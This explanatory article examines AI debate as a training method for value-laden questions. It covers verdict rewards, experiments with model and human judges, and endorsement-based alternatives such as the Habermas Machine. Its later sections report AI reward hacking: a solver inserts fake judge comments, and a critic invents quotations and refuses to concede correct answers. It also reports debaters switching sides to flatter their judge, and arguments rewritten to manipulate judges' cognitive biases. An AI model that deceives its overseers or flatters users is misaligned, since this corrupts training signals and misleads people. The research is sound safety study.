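# Rewarding agreement across opposed groups instead of a winner in AI debate

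## Debate, its reward and judges who remain divided

Debate is a proposed method in AI safety research for training AI systems on questions that their human supervisors cannot answer unaided. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge, usually a person, and the system whose side the judge picks gets a reward. The method suits questions with a right answer that argument can reveal. People will also ask AI systems other kinds of questions, such as whether a state should execute murderers or how many immigrants it should admit. Careful judges who have read the same debate on such a question may still disagree, so the verdict depends partly on who is judging. Research on public deliberation and social media has produced a different kind of reward, which goes to statements that people on opposing sides both endorse.

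### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, started from a limit of human feedback. A person who cannot program a robot to do a backflip can still watch its attempts and pick the better one, and a system can learn from those choices. The method breaks down once the work is so complicated that the person can no longer tell good from bad. Their remedy was to let a second AI system point out the flaws in the first one's answer, and to let the first reply. The simplest version of the game has five steps:

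1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. (The two may give the same one.)
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides which debater won.
5. The winner gains what the loser loses, so the game is zero-sum.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer, until the first debater objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If the first debater has no answer to that, Bali wins. The debate can leave out most of what could be said about Alaska and Bali because, if both debaters are good, each has already chosen the line of argument most likely to succeed. After training, the system can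 state its answer without a debate.

After each debate, the judge's choice assigns each debater a number, called the verdict reward, which is the only thing in the training procedure that stands for truth. A language model has a very large set of adjustable weights that determine how probable each possible reply is. Training shifts these weights slightly, so that statements like the winner's become more probable and statements like the loser's less so. After a great many debates, the model produces whatever tends to win. Irving and Askell (2019) write in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that the debaters train only to win. Because human verdicts are slow and expensive, Irving and colleagues also suggested training a separate model to predict them and letting that model decide most debates.

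The proposal's case that the winning answer should be true rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game. A liar has to keep a false answer consistent with everything the judge might check, while the opponent needs to find only one place where it fails. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph that two human debaters can see and the judge cannot. The honest player says that it shows a cat, and that a certain small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. The liar, who is arguing for a dog, has to explain the green and calls it a blade of grass. The honest player replies that there should then be more green above or below it. They continue until they disagree about a single pixel, which the honest player may show to the judge. In informal play, the honest side usually won.

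"AI safety via debate" also reports a small experiment without people. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise handwritten digits from a few visible pixels. Two programs took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time when six pixels were picked at random, and the right digit won 88.9% of the time when the debaters picked them. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. Much of the gain depended on making the dishonest program commit to one false digit in advance. Without that rule, the honest program won only 74.4% of six-pixel games and 59.7% of four-pixel games.

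The theoretical case is stronger, though it assumes perfect debaters. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a judge with limited time can check. PSPACE is a class believed to be far larger, and it includes perfect play in many board games. Irving and colleagues showed that a judge who could settle only NP problems by checking answers alone can settle any PSPACE problem by watching an optimal debate. Suppose the question is how many primes lie below some enormous number. One debater states the total and how many of those primes lie in the lower half of the range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must also be false, and the opponent says which. The first debater then divides that half, the opponent again picks the false part, and they continue until the range holds a single number. The judge only has to add, subtract and test whether that number is prime, and a first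 debater who lied about the total loses.

### Questions on which careful judges differ

The debates about the photograph and the prime count each narrow to a question that any competent judge would answer the same way. In some other debates, competent judges may still disagree about the final question.

Whether executions lower the murder rate is a factual question. The evidence may be poor, but two people who had all of it and reasoned well would have little left to argue about. Whether a state should execute murderers is a value question, on which people can agree about the facts and still disagree about the answer. Even if both sides accept the same figure for deterrence, one may hold that a state must never kill a prisoner and the other that some crimes deserve death. Real disputes usually mix the two kinds of question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement*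 (2021), people often take opposing views of the death penalty because they hold different beliefs about its effects, and a debate could help resolve that part of the dispute.

The choice of holiday also depends on values, but the traveller is the judge, so the traveller's own preferences settle which answer is right. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) models debate mathematically, using a function that measures how far each answer lies from the truth. Its examples include solving a set of equations, choosing a restaurant for tonight, and deciding which of two immigration policies is more socially beneficial. For the restaurant, the function can measure how dissatisfied the diner would be. The immigration question is harder to fit because somebody must first decide whose benefit counts and how much, and people who disagree about that will want different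 functions. Once the designer has chosen a function, a judge who departs from it counts as mistaken, whatever the reason.

Judges might remain divided even after much reflection. Philosophers call a moral disagreement radical, or deep, if it would persist even among people who knew the relevant facts and reasoned without bias or error, but they disagree about how common such disagreements are. One much-discussed candidate comes from the psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett, who traced a difference in violence between white Americans in the South and the North to a Southern "culture of honor" that permits harsh responses to small insults. The philosopher John Doris and colleagues tentatively argued that ignorance of facts does not plausibly explain this difference, so it might persist even if people were fully informed and reasoned well. Critics reply that people on both sides may not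 have thought systematically about their moral beliefs.

Moral realists, who hold that there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks, have further replies. Some disagreements are only apparent, because the same principle recommends different conduct in different circumstances. Others come from self-interest or prejudice. Derek Parfit added that people have pursued secular moral reasoning for only a short time, so that it is too early to give up on convergence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats confident estimates of the extent of radical disagreement as premature, since philosophers have not even settled what counts as a shortcoming in moral reasoning. (Is a judgment worse because emotion influenced it?)

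A designer of training methods can leave that dispute open. One can accept deep disagreement without accepting relativism, the view that moral truth varies with the person or the culture, and *An Alternative to Relativism* defends that position. A training run is also limited to the judges its developers can recruit and the time those judges can spare. Even if Parfit's hope is sound, the convergence may be centuries off, and until then thoughtful judges will vote on both sides.

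Irving and Askell define human values, roughly, as whatever leads people to choose one option over another, corrected by reflection and "with differences between groups of people taken into account". They take no side on whether some actions are objectively good, and observe that such goodness is not available as a training target anyway. They aim for the answer a person would give in what philosophers call reflective equilibrium, with all the world's knowledge, unlimited time to think and a warning about every bias. Even then, they expect individuals and cultures to disagree, but most of their paper concerns the values of a single person because that problem is already hard.

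They advise caution on the disagreements that remain. A system that recognises that a question depends on such a disagreement can choose an action that is reasonable on every view, or hand the matter back to people for more deliberation. They think inaction is usually a safe fallback, though they grant that a driver whose brakes have failed must swerve one way or the other. This fallback applies to fewer cases than it may seem to. If a government cannot agree on an immigration quota, the existing quota stays in place, which favours those who already preferred it.

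Irving and Askell mainly asked for experiments. They pictured debate as an amplifier that might help a judge who is willing to drop a bias once someone exposes it, but make matters worse with a judge who welcomes arguments that appeal to it. Nobody knew which kind of judge most people would be, and trouble might appear only when people discuss value-laden questions in ordinary language. The language models of 2019 could not hold such a discussion, although newer ones can, so Irving and Askell proposed using human debaters instead.

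The researchers who propose such tests acknowledge a difficulty. To score a debate, the experimenter needs to know the right answer, and people seldom agree on one when the question depends on values. They suggest a partial solution based on a study in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with around 5,000 résumés under names that sounded either white or African American. The name alone changed the chance of a reply. Nobody knows whether a given applicant deserves a call, but most people agree that the name should not decide it, so an experimenter could check whether a few rounds of debate weaken its influence. This would be a fair test of whether debate removes a bias, but it works because nearly everyone already condemns that bias. There is no similar agreement about the death penalty.

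The same assumption lies behind another of their suggestions, a majority vote among several judges. Condorcet's jury theorem supports such a vote. If each judge is somewhat more likely to be right than wrong, and the judges err independently, a large majority is very likely to be right. When judges disagree because of their values rather than a mistake, the vote counts how many hold each view.

### Endorsement in place of a verdict

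The main alternative scores a text by how much people on opposing sides endorse it, instead of picking a winner. Endorsement means a person's stated agreement with the text, usually given on a rating scale. A consensus statement is a text written so that the members of a divided group will endorse it. A bridging objective is any score that rises when people who usually disagree both approve of the same text. For example, if a dispute has ten readers on each side, one text might please all ten on one side and nobody on the other, while a second pleases five on each side. A plain vote count ties the two texts at ten approvals each, but a bridging objective ranks the second higher.

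Designers can use such a score to write new texts or to choose among existing ones. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine writes new texts, drafting statements for a group from its members' opinions. Community Notes, on the social network X, chooses among notes that users write on posts that may mislead, and displays those that raters of differing viewpoints find helpful. Ordering existing texts this way is called bridging-based ranking. It can find only agreement that somebody has already put into words. A system that writes can try new wording, which gives it more room to find both real common ground and phrases that merely collect good ratings.

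The two approaches have separate origins. The Habermas Machine is named after Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026), the German philosopher and social theorist, who tied the validity of a norm to agreement under demanding conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, his 1992 version of the principle holds that a norm of action is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it as a participant in rational discourse. Discourse here means an exchange of reasons under rules. Anyone able to speak and act may take part, question any assertion, introduce new ones, and express attitudes, desires and needs, and nobody may use coercion to stop them. Only the "unforced force of the better argument" should move the participants. A favorable rating on a scale shows only that some people agreed, for whatever reason, whereas Habermas asked what everyone affected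 could agree to after argument. Objections to the machine based on his theory start from this difference.

Bridging came out of worries about social media. Platforms commonly rank posts by the clicks, comments and shares each post is expected to attract, which can reward people for being divisive. In the Belfer Center's *Bridging-Based Ranking* (2022), Aviv Ovadya proposed rewarding content that leads to positive interactions across diverse audiences, including on divisive topics. In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) stated the aim more generally as increasing mutual understanding and trust across divides. They deny that this means getting everyone to believe the same things, and they want to leave room for productive conflict.

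Understanding and trust are hard to measure, so Ovadya and Thorburn look for signs that a computer can count. One is "diverse approval", which occurs when people who would normally disagree with a person approve of something that person produces. Most bridging objectives are attempts to turn this sign into a formula. They offer it as a heuristic, and two people can approve of the same sentence without understanding each other any better. Ovadya and Thorburn found diverse approval already in use on YourView, a not-for-profit site that ran in Australia before the 2013 federal election. Each participant had a credibility rating, which depended mainly on how much support their comments on an issue drew from people who disagreed with them about it.

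## What a win-or-lose reward teaches when judges are divided

Suppose a developer trains two debaters on whether a state should execute murderers, and recruits 100 judges. Sixty lean towards side A, forty lean towards side B, and no argument will change their minds. The winner receives +1 and the loser receives −1. Because the judges' views are fixed, we can work out exactly what this reward teaches.

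### Sixty judges against forty

If the developer draws one judge at random for each debate, side A's debater wins 60% of the time. Its expected reward is 0.6 × (+1) + 0.4 × (−1) = +0.2, and the expected reward of side B's debater is −0.2. These numbers stay the same whether A's debater makes a careful case, lies or says something irrelevant. Each debate still gives a reward of +1 or −1, so training will make some statements more probable than others, but only because of which judge was drawn. Over many debates these random effects cancel out. If all 100 judges vote and the majority decides, side A's debater gets +1 every time and side B's gets −1, so there are no random effects.

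A debater with an assigned side therefore learns nothing about how to argue. But in the game Irving and colleagues proposed, each debater chooses its own answer, and the reward affects that choice. The table gives a debater's expected reward when one randomly chosen judge decides, assuming that each debater is equally likely to win if both give the same answer.

| | Opponent answers A | Opponent answers B |
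|---|---|---|
| Debater answers A | 0 | +0.2 |
| Debater answers B | −0.2 | 0 |

Whatever the opponent does, the expected reward for arguing A is 0.2 higher than for arguing B. Training moves both debaters towards A, and the finished system, which answers without a debate, will answer A to everyone. A majority vote of all 100 judges raises the advantage from 0.2 to 1. With smaller panels drawn at random, the advantage is in between, at about 0.3 with three judges and a little over 0.4 with seven. Condorcet's jury theorem doesn't help here, since adding judges only increases the advantage of the side most of them already favour. A developer who happened to recruit 40 judges for A and 60 for B would get a system that answers B.

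Some real judges can be persuaded. Suppose 20 of the 100 are open to argument, with 15 leaning to A and 5 to B. That leaves 45 judges fixed on A and 35 fixed on B. With one judge drawn at random, A's expected reward runs from −0.1, if its debater loses all 20, to +0.3, if it wins them all. Under a majority vote, A needs 6 of the 20 and B needs 16. Either way, the debaters can gain only by influencing those 20 people, so if the 20 happen to like a confident tone, training will produce one. Suppose A's debater makes a concession that leads all 35 firm opponents to regard its case as fair, though they still vote against it. The concession doesn't raise the debater's reward, and insulting the same 35 people wouldn't lower it. A score that counted each group's approval separately could register the concession.

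The same arithmetic applies to a factual question, such as whether executions lower the murder rate, if the judges are equally stubborn. The hope is that good evidence will move judges towards the right answer, and an experimenter who knows the answer can count how many it moved. On a value question, the experimenter can count how many judges changed sides but cannot score the change as an improvement or a loss.

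### Verdicts without an answer key

Most experiments on disputed questions use language models as judges, because models are cheap and fast. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, collected about 900 questions that they treat as having no single right answer. The questions range from moral dilemmas and US immigration policy to whether biting one's nails in public is rude. When a question had enough human answers, they generally kept it only if the more popular answer had at most 70% support, so a 60/40 split is typical of what they wanted.

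Five models, none newer than 2024, handled these questions in several roles. Each model answered directly, with the option of calling the question debatable, compared two short written cases, one for each side, and judged a three-round debate between two copies of itself. The judge could always declare a tie, which the original debate game does not allow. The table shows how often each model stayed neutral on 100 topics from ProCon, a website that sets out arguments on public controversies.

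| Model | Answering directly | Comparing two written cases | Judging a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 90% | 1% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 18% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94% | under 1% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | under 1% | 64% |
| Mistral 7B | 99% | 13% | 38% |

GPT-4o, for example, called 94% of these topics debatable when answering and then picked a winner in 72% of the debates about them. These results can be consistent, since a judge can think one side argued better and still regard the question as open. But the share of ties depended mostly on which model judged and very little on which models debated, and Radharapu and colleagues conclude that judges hold on to their initial stance. Their count of ties is only indirect evidence for that, since a judge could declare the same number of winners while favouring different sides each time. The judges' written reasons are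 better evidence, and they included standards that many careful people would reject. In moral dilemmas the judges tended to favour saving more lives, and on citizenship for children born in the United States to undocumented immigrants they relied on constitutional precedent.

A more direct test is to run many debates on one question and see whether the same side keeps winning. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, did this with 145 questions that have no known answers, most of them moral dilemmas. They kept only questions on which each of four models gave a stable answer when asked several times and in different words, and they took that answer to be the model's belief. The models debated one another in every pairing, each arguing both sides. The judge was a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was told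 to be objective. When both debaters wrote at the same time, Haiku judged each question 24 times and chose the same side in about 85% of those judgments. Choosing at random would have produced about 58%. Carro and colleagues think the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial part, but they did not measure those beliefs, and some dilemmas may have a side that is easier to defend.

The debaters also won more often when they argued for what they believed. Carro and colleagues read this as support for the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie, since a model that argues against its own belief is, in a sense, lying. But the debaters may have won more often because the judge, Haiku, already shared their beliefs, having learned from much the same kind of text. In another result that fits this explanation, GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments by the same model, one for its belief and one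 against, without being told which was which. It rated the arguments against the belief as clearer and more relevant. If that rating is sound, the side that lost more often made the better arguments, and rewarding debaters for winning the verdict would have trained them away from those arguments.

Before some of the debates, each model could choose its side after reading a description of the judge, which Carro and colleagues had written to clash with the model's belief. A model that put duty above retribution, for instance, read that its judge was vindictive and inclined towards vigilante justice. The models frequently dropped their own position for the one the judge seemed likely to hold, but they rarely switched without a description. They did this when simply asked to persuade, without having been trained to win these debates. In the 60/40 example, a debater that can guess each judge's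 leaning does better by agreeing with whoever is judging than by always answering A, so a system trained to win would tend to tell users what they already think.

Giovannelli and Kent (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, deliberately changed the judge's standard. The debate was about whether free will exists, another question with no known answer. One copy of OpenAI's o4-mini argued as an empiricist and another as a believer in the supernatural. A third copy scored each challenge and each reply from 0 to 1, once for logic and once for ethics, and combined the two scores using weights the experimenters had set. The side with the higher combined score won the exchange if the gap was large enough.

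The winner can depend on how the judge weighs logic and ethics. Suppose a challenge scores 0.8 for logic and 0.3 for ethics, and the reply scores 0.4 and 0.9. The challenge wins if only logic counts, and the reply wins if only ethics counts. In the actual experiment, with ten runs for each setting, the empiricist came out ahead when the judge weighed logic alone or logic and ethics together, because the supernaturalist could not offer claims that evidence might refute. When the judge applied only an ethics of duty, the supernaturalist came out ahead with similar arguments.

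The experiment covered only one topic and ten runs, and it is odd to settle a metaphysical question by ethics alone. The experimenters also wrote the standards into the judge's instructions, so some change was to be expected. Human judges, though, bring their own weights without being instructed. In a debate about executions, one judge may give most weight to deterrence and another to a prisoner's right to live. A developer who picks the judges therefore also picks a mixture of weights, intentionally or not.

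### Judges with opposed beliefs and a known answer

Experiments with human judges have mostly used questions with known answers. They show whether people who start from opposed beliefs will change their minds at all, but not which side of a value dispute ought to win.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics as judges. They assessed claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against journal articles. In a debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued over three rounds about whether a claim was true or false, and the judge could question them. In the comparison condition, a single GPT-4o adviser argued for one answer, which was right about half the time. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with the single adviser fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

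Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both camps, from 64.2% to 71.1% among mainstream judges and from 62.0% to 69.0% among sceptics. With the single adviser, accuracy fell to 56% among mainstream judges but rose to 64% among sceptics. Debate therefore beat the adviser by 15 points among mainstream judges and by fewer than five among sceptics, where the gap could be due to chance.

This is good news for debate, since people with opposed outlooks improved by the same amount, but it is weaker evidence about value questions. The judges kept their first answers in about three quarters of the debate sessions. The two camps also began with nearly the same accuracy, which suggests that their general views about the pandemic did not divide them sharply on these claims. A sceptic can agree that a home-made cloth mask blocks less than a surgical one, but the experiment did not test judges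 on whether a government should have made people wear either.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) divided its judges more carefully. The researchers wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and arranged for about half of the judges to begin with the wrong general belief. They collected 507 human judgments across several conditions. Among people who each read one debate and judged it alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while advice from a single adviser did not improve accuracy. Guessing between the two answers would give 50%, so debate moved the judges from below chance to not far above it.

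Voting did better. When Carro and colleagues combined the human judgments by majority, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, and when they gave confident judges more weight, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Condorcet's theorem would lead us to expect a result like this. But without the answer key, a developer could not distinguish this case from the 60/40 one, because the votes show a majority in both and don't reveal whether the minority made a mistake or held a different value.

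The language-model judges in the same study did less well. Carro and colleagues instructed copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either the right or the wrong general belief, and put them in panels of three. After reading the same debate, judges with the right belief rose from 91.2% to 97.1% accuracy while those with the wrong belief fell from 10.9% to 3.9%, which widened the gap between them. Other models reacted differently. When Gemini 2.5 Pro judged alone with the wrong belief, for example, its accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%.

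Discussion then brought the Claude judges closer together because those in the minority tended to give in to the majority. Minority judges changed their answers 25% of the time, compared with 8% for majority judges. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 54% and 5%. Minority judges gave way more often when they were right than when they were wrong, though panels that mixed different models showed the opposite pattern. Carro and colleagues could see that giving way did harm because they knew the correct answers. On a value question, judges who gave in to a majority would look just like judges who had reached an agreement.

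### What wins over the remaining judges

If only some judges are open to argument, what they respond to matters a great deal. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this with detective stories whose culprits they knew. In each debate, one side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. They then had a language model rewrite one side's arguments. Some versions put a chosen piece of evidence early to influence how judges saw the rest, some were longer, some used professional-sounding jargon and some contained logical fallacies. The rewriting helped the truthful side in half of the altered debates and the other side in the rest.

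Each of 369 people judged one debate. The rewriting shifted their choices by 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). None of the four techniques had a statistically significant effect individually, though all four estimates were in the same direction. Liu and colleagues had screened the debates, keeping a rewritten version only if it swayed at least one of six language models towards the rewritten side and none towards the other. The 8.6-point shift therefore measures the effect of techniques that had already worked on some judge, which a training process would also select.

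In the 60/40 example, raising a debater's chance of winning by 8.6 percentage points raises its expected reward by 0.17, almost as much as the 0.2 that side A gets from its majority. Only about 30% of the participants correctly named the side with the manipulated arguments, and they chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else.

Speaking order may also matter. Participants in the detective experiment were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But there were only four stories, each with a fixed order, so the two in which the truthful side spoke first may just have been easier. In the moral debates of 2025, where the debaters took turns, the model judge favoured the second speaker. A developer can even out this advantage by alternating the order, but the advantage of a persuasive style is harder to even out.

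Because the detective stories have solutions, Liu and colleagues could identify each wrong verdict. A debate about immigration has no such solution. If a judge who opposed a larger quota supports one after the debate, the judge may have learned of a new consideration or may have given in to a long speech full of technical terms. The debater receives +1 in both cases, with no solution to show which happened.

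### The case for keeping a verdict

A verdict is still useful. Some decisions, such as the size of an immigration quota, cannot wait for agreement. A verdict gives a definite answer, and a debater has to defend a position specific enough for its opponent to attack. Radharapu and colleagues, whose benchmark treats neutrality as the better response, accept that developers will sometimes want a model to take a stand on a disputed question. They give the example of alcohol, which is legal in some countries and illegal in others.

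A 60/40 majority still has some value as a guide. Elections settle value questions by counting votes, and the losers usually accept the result, partly because everyone eligible could vote and partly because they may win next time. But in a training run, the developer hires the judges, and the people who later use the system have no vote.

A win-or-lose reward also gives a debater a reason to look for flaws in the other's answer. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton's blog post about experiments at Google DeepMind, compares the second debater to a motivated defence lawyer who attacks the first debater's answer as hard as possible, whether or not it is correct. The developer keeps only the first debater's opening answer, so the second debater may even bluff, provided that the pressure improves that answer. Designs in which the two systems cooperate give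 up some of this pressure.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) report the experiments in a paper with the same title. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which means training a model on rewards assigned by another model. The researchers trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with known answers, but used those answers only to measure the results, not in the debate training. A weaker Gemini model judged each solution eight times. The solver received the share of votes in its favour, r, and the critic received 1 − r, which is the verdict reward on a different scale.

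Without a critic, the solver soon learned to fool the judge by inserting remarks that posed as the judge's own comments. It did this in about 90% of cases by the time training was 30% complete. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, a failure that researchers call reward hacking. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and then held steady. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues care more about the steadiness than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has started to fall and training should stop.

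When Kenton and colleagues set no limit on the length of critiques, the critic wrote more and more and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long critiques. They restored the balance by capping critiques at 150 words or fewer. Late in training, the critic rarely conceded that a solution was right, even when instructed to. Against a deliberately weakened judge, it invented quotations and wrote in capital letters. The reward alone produced these manipulative arguments, whereas Liu and colleagues had to ask for them in their experiment.

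*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests, without training any models, whether a critic helps a weaker judge tell right answers from wrong ones. The tasks were programming problems and visual logic puzzles with known answers. In three of five pairings of models, judges who heard from a critic scored 7 to 16 points higher on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, than judges who heard only from the system that proposed the answer. Most of the gain came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers, and nearly all of it came from the critic's first statement. The other two pairings showed no benefit.

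Debate helped in pairings where the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct answers and where the judge checked the critic's claims instead of trusting them. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings are few, and they leave open whether the same holds when no program can check the answer.

Part of this benefit should carry over to value questions, because most value disputes contain checkable claims. If a debater defends executions with a false figure for deterrence, its opponent has an incentive to expose it, and the COVID-19 experiment suggests that judges with opposed outlooks can both benefit from such corrections. An opponent can also point out inconsistencies, such as calling the right to life absolute for prisoners but making exceptions for soldiers. A developer who dropped the verdict entirely would need another way to get false claims and inconsistencies exposed.

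Once the false figures and inconsistencies are gone, the critic's remaining objections express different priorities. Any immigration quota is too high for some people and too low for others, so a critic can always make a sincere complaint, and its reward depends on whether the judge agrees. The condition that Elasky and colleagues found also stops making sense, because a critic cannot be better than the judge at recognising the correct quota if people who know all the facts disagree about what would make a quota correct.

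Reward hacking is also harder to detect on value questions. Kenton and colleagues detected it by comparing the judge's verdicts with an answer key, but value questions have none. A rising reward could mean that the arguments have improved or that the debater has found a weakness in the judge, and the reward alone can't show which. Kenton and colleagues warn that value judgments may behave differently from mathematics, since a judge may find it much harder to tell a plausible or flattering argument from a sound one.

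Brown-Cohen and Kenton plan to extend debate training to "fuzzy" tasks, whose answers no program can grade. They suggest that a more powerful model could supply the reference answers while smaller models debate and judge. That might work for deciding whether a piece of code will be easy to maintain, because a stronger programmer is probably a better judge of that. For a question such as where to set an immigration quota, the same method would measure how closely the trained model's priorities had come to match the stronger model's.

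## How the Habermas Machine writes a consensus statement

When developers have no correct answer to check against, they can ask people who disagree whether they accept a particular text. Researchers at Google DeepMind built two systems that use this approach, an unnamed one in 2022 and the Habermas Machine in 2024. Both write consensus statements for small groups discussing political issues.

### The 2022 predecessor

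In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) started with Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They wrote 152 questions about British public affairs by hand and had Chinchilla write thousands more in the same style. After removing any that seemed likely to draw extremist or discriminatory replies, they had 2,922 questions. They recruited people through an online platform and put them in groups of four or five, where each member wrote a short opinion on a question. Chinchilla drafted candidate consensus statements from these opinions, and the members rated each statement for agreement and quality on seven-point scales.

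The researchers fine-tuned Chinchilla (trained it further) on the candidate statements whose average quality rating was 6 or more. They ignored the agreement ratings at this stage because they wanted the model to keep producing statements with varied stances. They used the agreement ratings to train a second model, called a reward model, which predicts how far a person would agree with a statement, given the question and that person's opinion. They ran the whole cycle twice.

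To choose a statement for a group, the system drafted 16 candidates, predicted each member's agreement with each one, and combined the predictions with a formula from welfare economics:

W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

Here u₁ to uₙ are the members' predicted levels of agreement, and α sets how much weight the formula gives the least satisfied member. When α is 0, W is the ordinary average. As α grows, W approaches the lowest score in the group. The formula is undefined at α = 1, so the geometric mean replaces it. Suppose one statement scores 7, 7, 7, 7 and 1, and another scores 5 with everybody. The first has the higher average, 5.8 against 5, but its lowest score is 1 rather than 5. The researchers tried different values of α with real groups and found no reliable difference in either the average rating or the lowest one. They report most of their results for the plain average.

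More than 70% of the time, new participants preferred these statements to those of a Chinchilla model that had been prompted but not fine-tuned. The researchers also mixed the statements with opinions written by other group members. The best-rated statement beat the best-rated opinion in 65% of comparisons, and in 59.5% when the question came from a topic that was not in the training data. Members began on different sides in about half of the discussions. In 40.8% of those, the model produced at least one statement that every member agreed with at least somewhat.

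The model's statements depended to some degree on what the particular group members had written, so they were not only generalities that would suit any group. Bakker and colleagues tested this by sometimes withholding one or two members' opinions from the model without telling anyone. Those members agreed less with the resulting statement, by 0.47 points on the seven-point scale, though they rated its quality about the same.

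One published example concerns whether to lower speed limits. Two members were broadly content with the existing limits, although one of them wanted lower limits in built-up areas. The third wanted lower limits to reduce pollution, tyre dust and deaths. The model's statement describes the current limits as appropriate and recommends stricter enforcement near schools and more education about how speed affects fuel use and pollution. It includes some of the third member's reasons but omits the proposal to lower the limits.

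### From private opinions to a final vote

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, kept the two-model design, replaced the welfare formula with a vote and let members criticise the first result. A total of 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom took part in the research. The members of a group never spoke to one another. Each dealt privately with the machine, as the parties to a dispute sometimes do with a human mediator who visits them in separate rooms. One question took about 15 minutes:

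1. Each member writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words, usually with reasons.
2. A fine-tuned 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model reads all the opinions and drafts 16 candidate statements.
3. The personalised reward model predicts how each member would rank the 16.
4. A simulated election turns the predicted rankings into one winner. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 to get several winners.
5. The members rate and rank these statements, and the same voting rule, now applied to real votes, picks the group's favourite.
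6. Each member writes a private critique of the favourite.
7. The system reads the opinions, the favourite and the critiques, and produces revised statements in the same way. The members rate and rank those too.
8. Each member chooses between the winning initial statement and the winning revised one.

According to *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025), people rank four statements. The voting rule is the Schulze method, a form of ranked-choice voting in which near-identical candidates do not split the vote.

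The personalised reward model is a single model that serves everybody. It is personalised in the sense that it reads a member's own opinion, and later the critique, before predicting what that member will like. It gives each statement a number, r, and the difference between two numbers determines the predicted chance that the member prefers statement a to statement b:

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_a − r_b))

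If the two numbers are equal, the chance is 50%. If a's number is higher by 1, it is about 73%. To train the model, the researchers broke people's real rankings into pairs and adjusted the weights to make their actual choices more probable. Sorting the statements by r then gives a predicted ranking for each member.

If this model mispredicts a member's preferences, that member's vote in the simulated election is wrong. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, a 2025 essay by members of the team, warns that language models may predict preferences less accurately for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words. They would then have less influence on the result, even though the rule counts every vote equally. The essay suggests showing members their predicted preferences so they can correct mistakes.

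The team used predicted endorsement to select statements but did not train the writing model directly to increase it. The writing model learned from statements that people had rated as high in quality, and the election chose among its 16 drafts. This puts less optimization pressure on the writing model than the verdict reward puts on a debater, because a draft that exploits a quirk of the reward model can win only if it happens to be among the 16. The members' own votes are a further check, although members can choose only among the statements the system shows them.

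### Training data and ablations

The training data came from 2,473 people in 578 groups, who discussed 1,630 questions. The reward model has 1.4 billion parameters, about a fiftieth as many as the writing model. The researchers kept 12 topics out of the training data to test the system on unfamiliar subjects.

They also ran ablations, experiments that remove one component to measure its contribution. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, the simulated election (the reward model and voting rule together) contributed most to producing statements that groups strongly endorsed. In Bakker and colleagues' 2022 regression on agreement ratings, by contrast, fine-tuning the writing model had an effect of 0.40, while choosing the best of 16 drafts added only 0.12. The later system trained its reward model on data from more people and combined predictions differently, and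 either change could explain the difference.

The small reward model also performed better than a much larger off-the-shelf model that had not been trained on people's rankings. Similarly, Tessler and colleagues found some evidence that their fine-tuned Chinchilla system outperformed Gemini 1.5 Pro given only instructions. Both comparisons used models that are now old, so they don't establish that a current model would still need special training. But they suggest that predicting what particular people will accept is partly separate from general ability.

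### The comparison with human mediators

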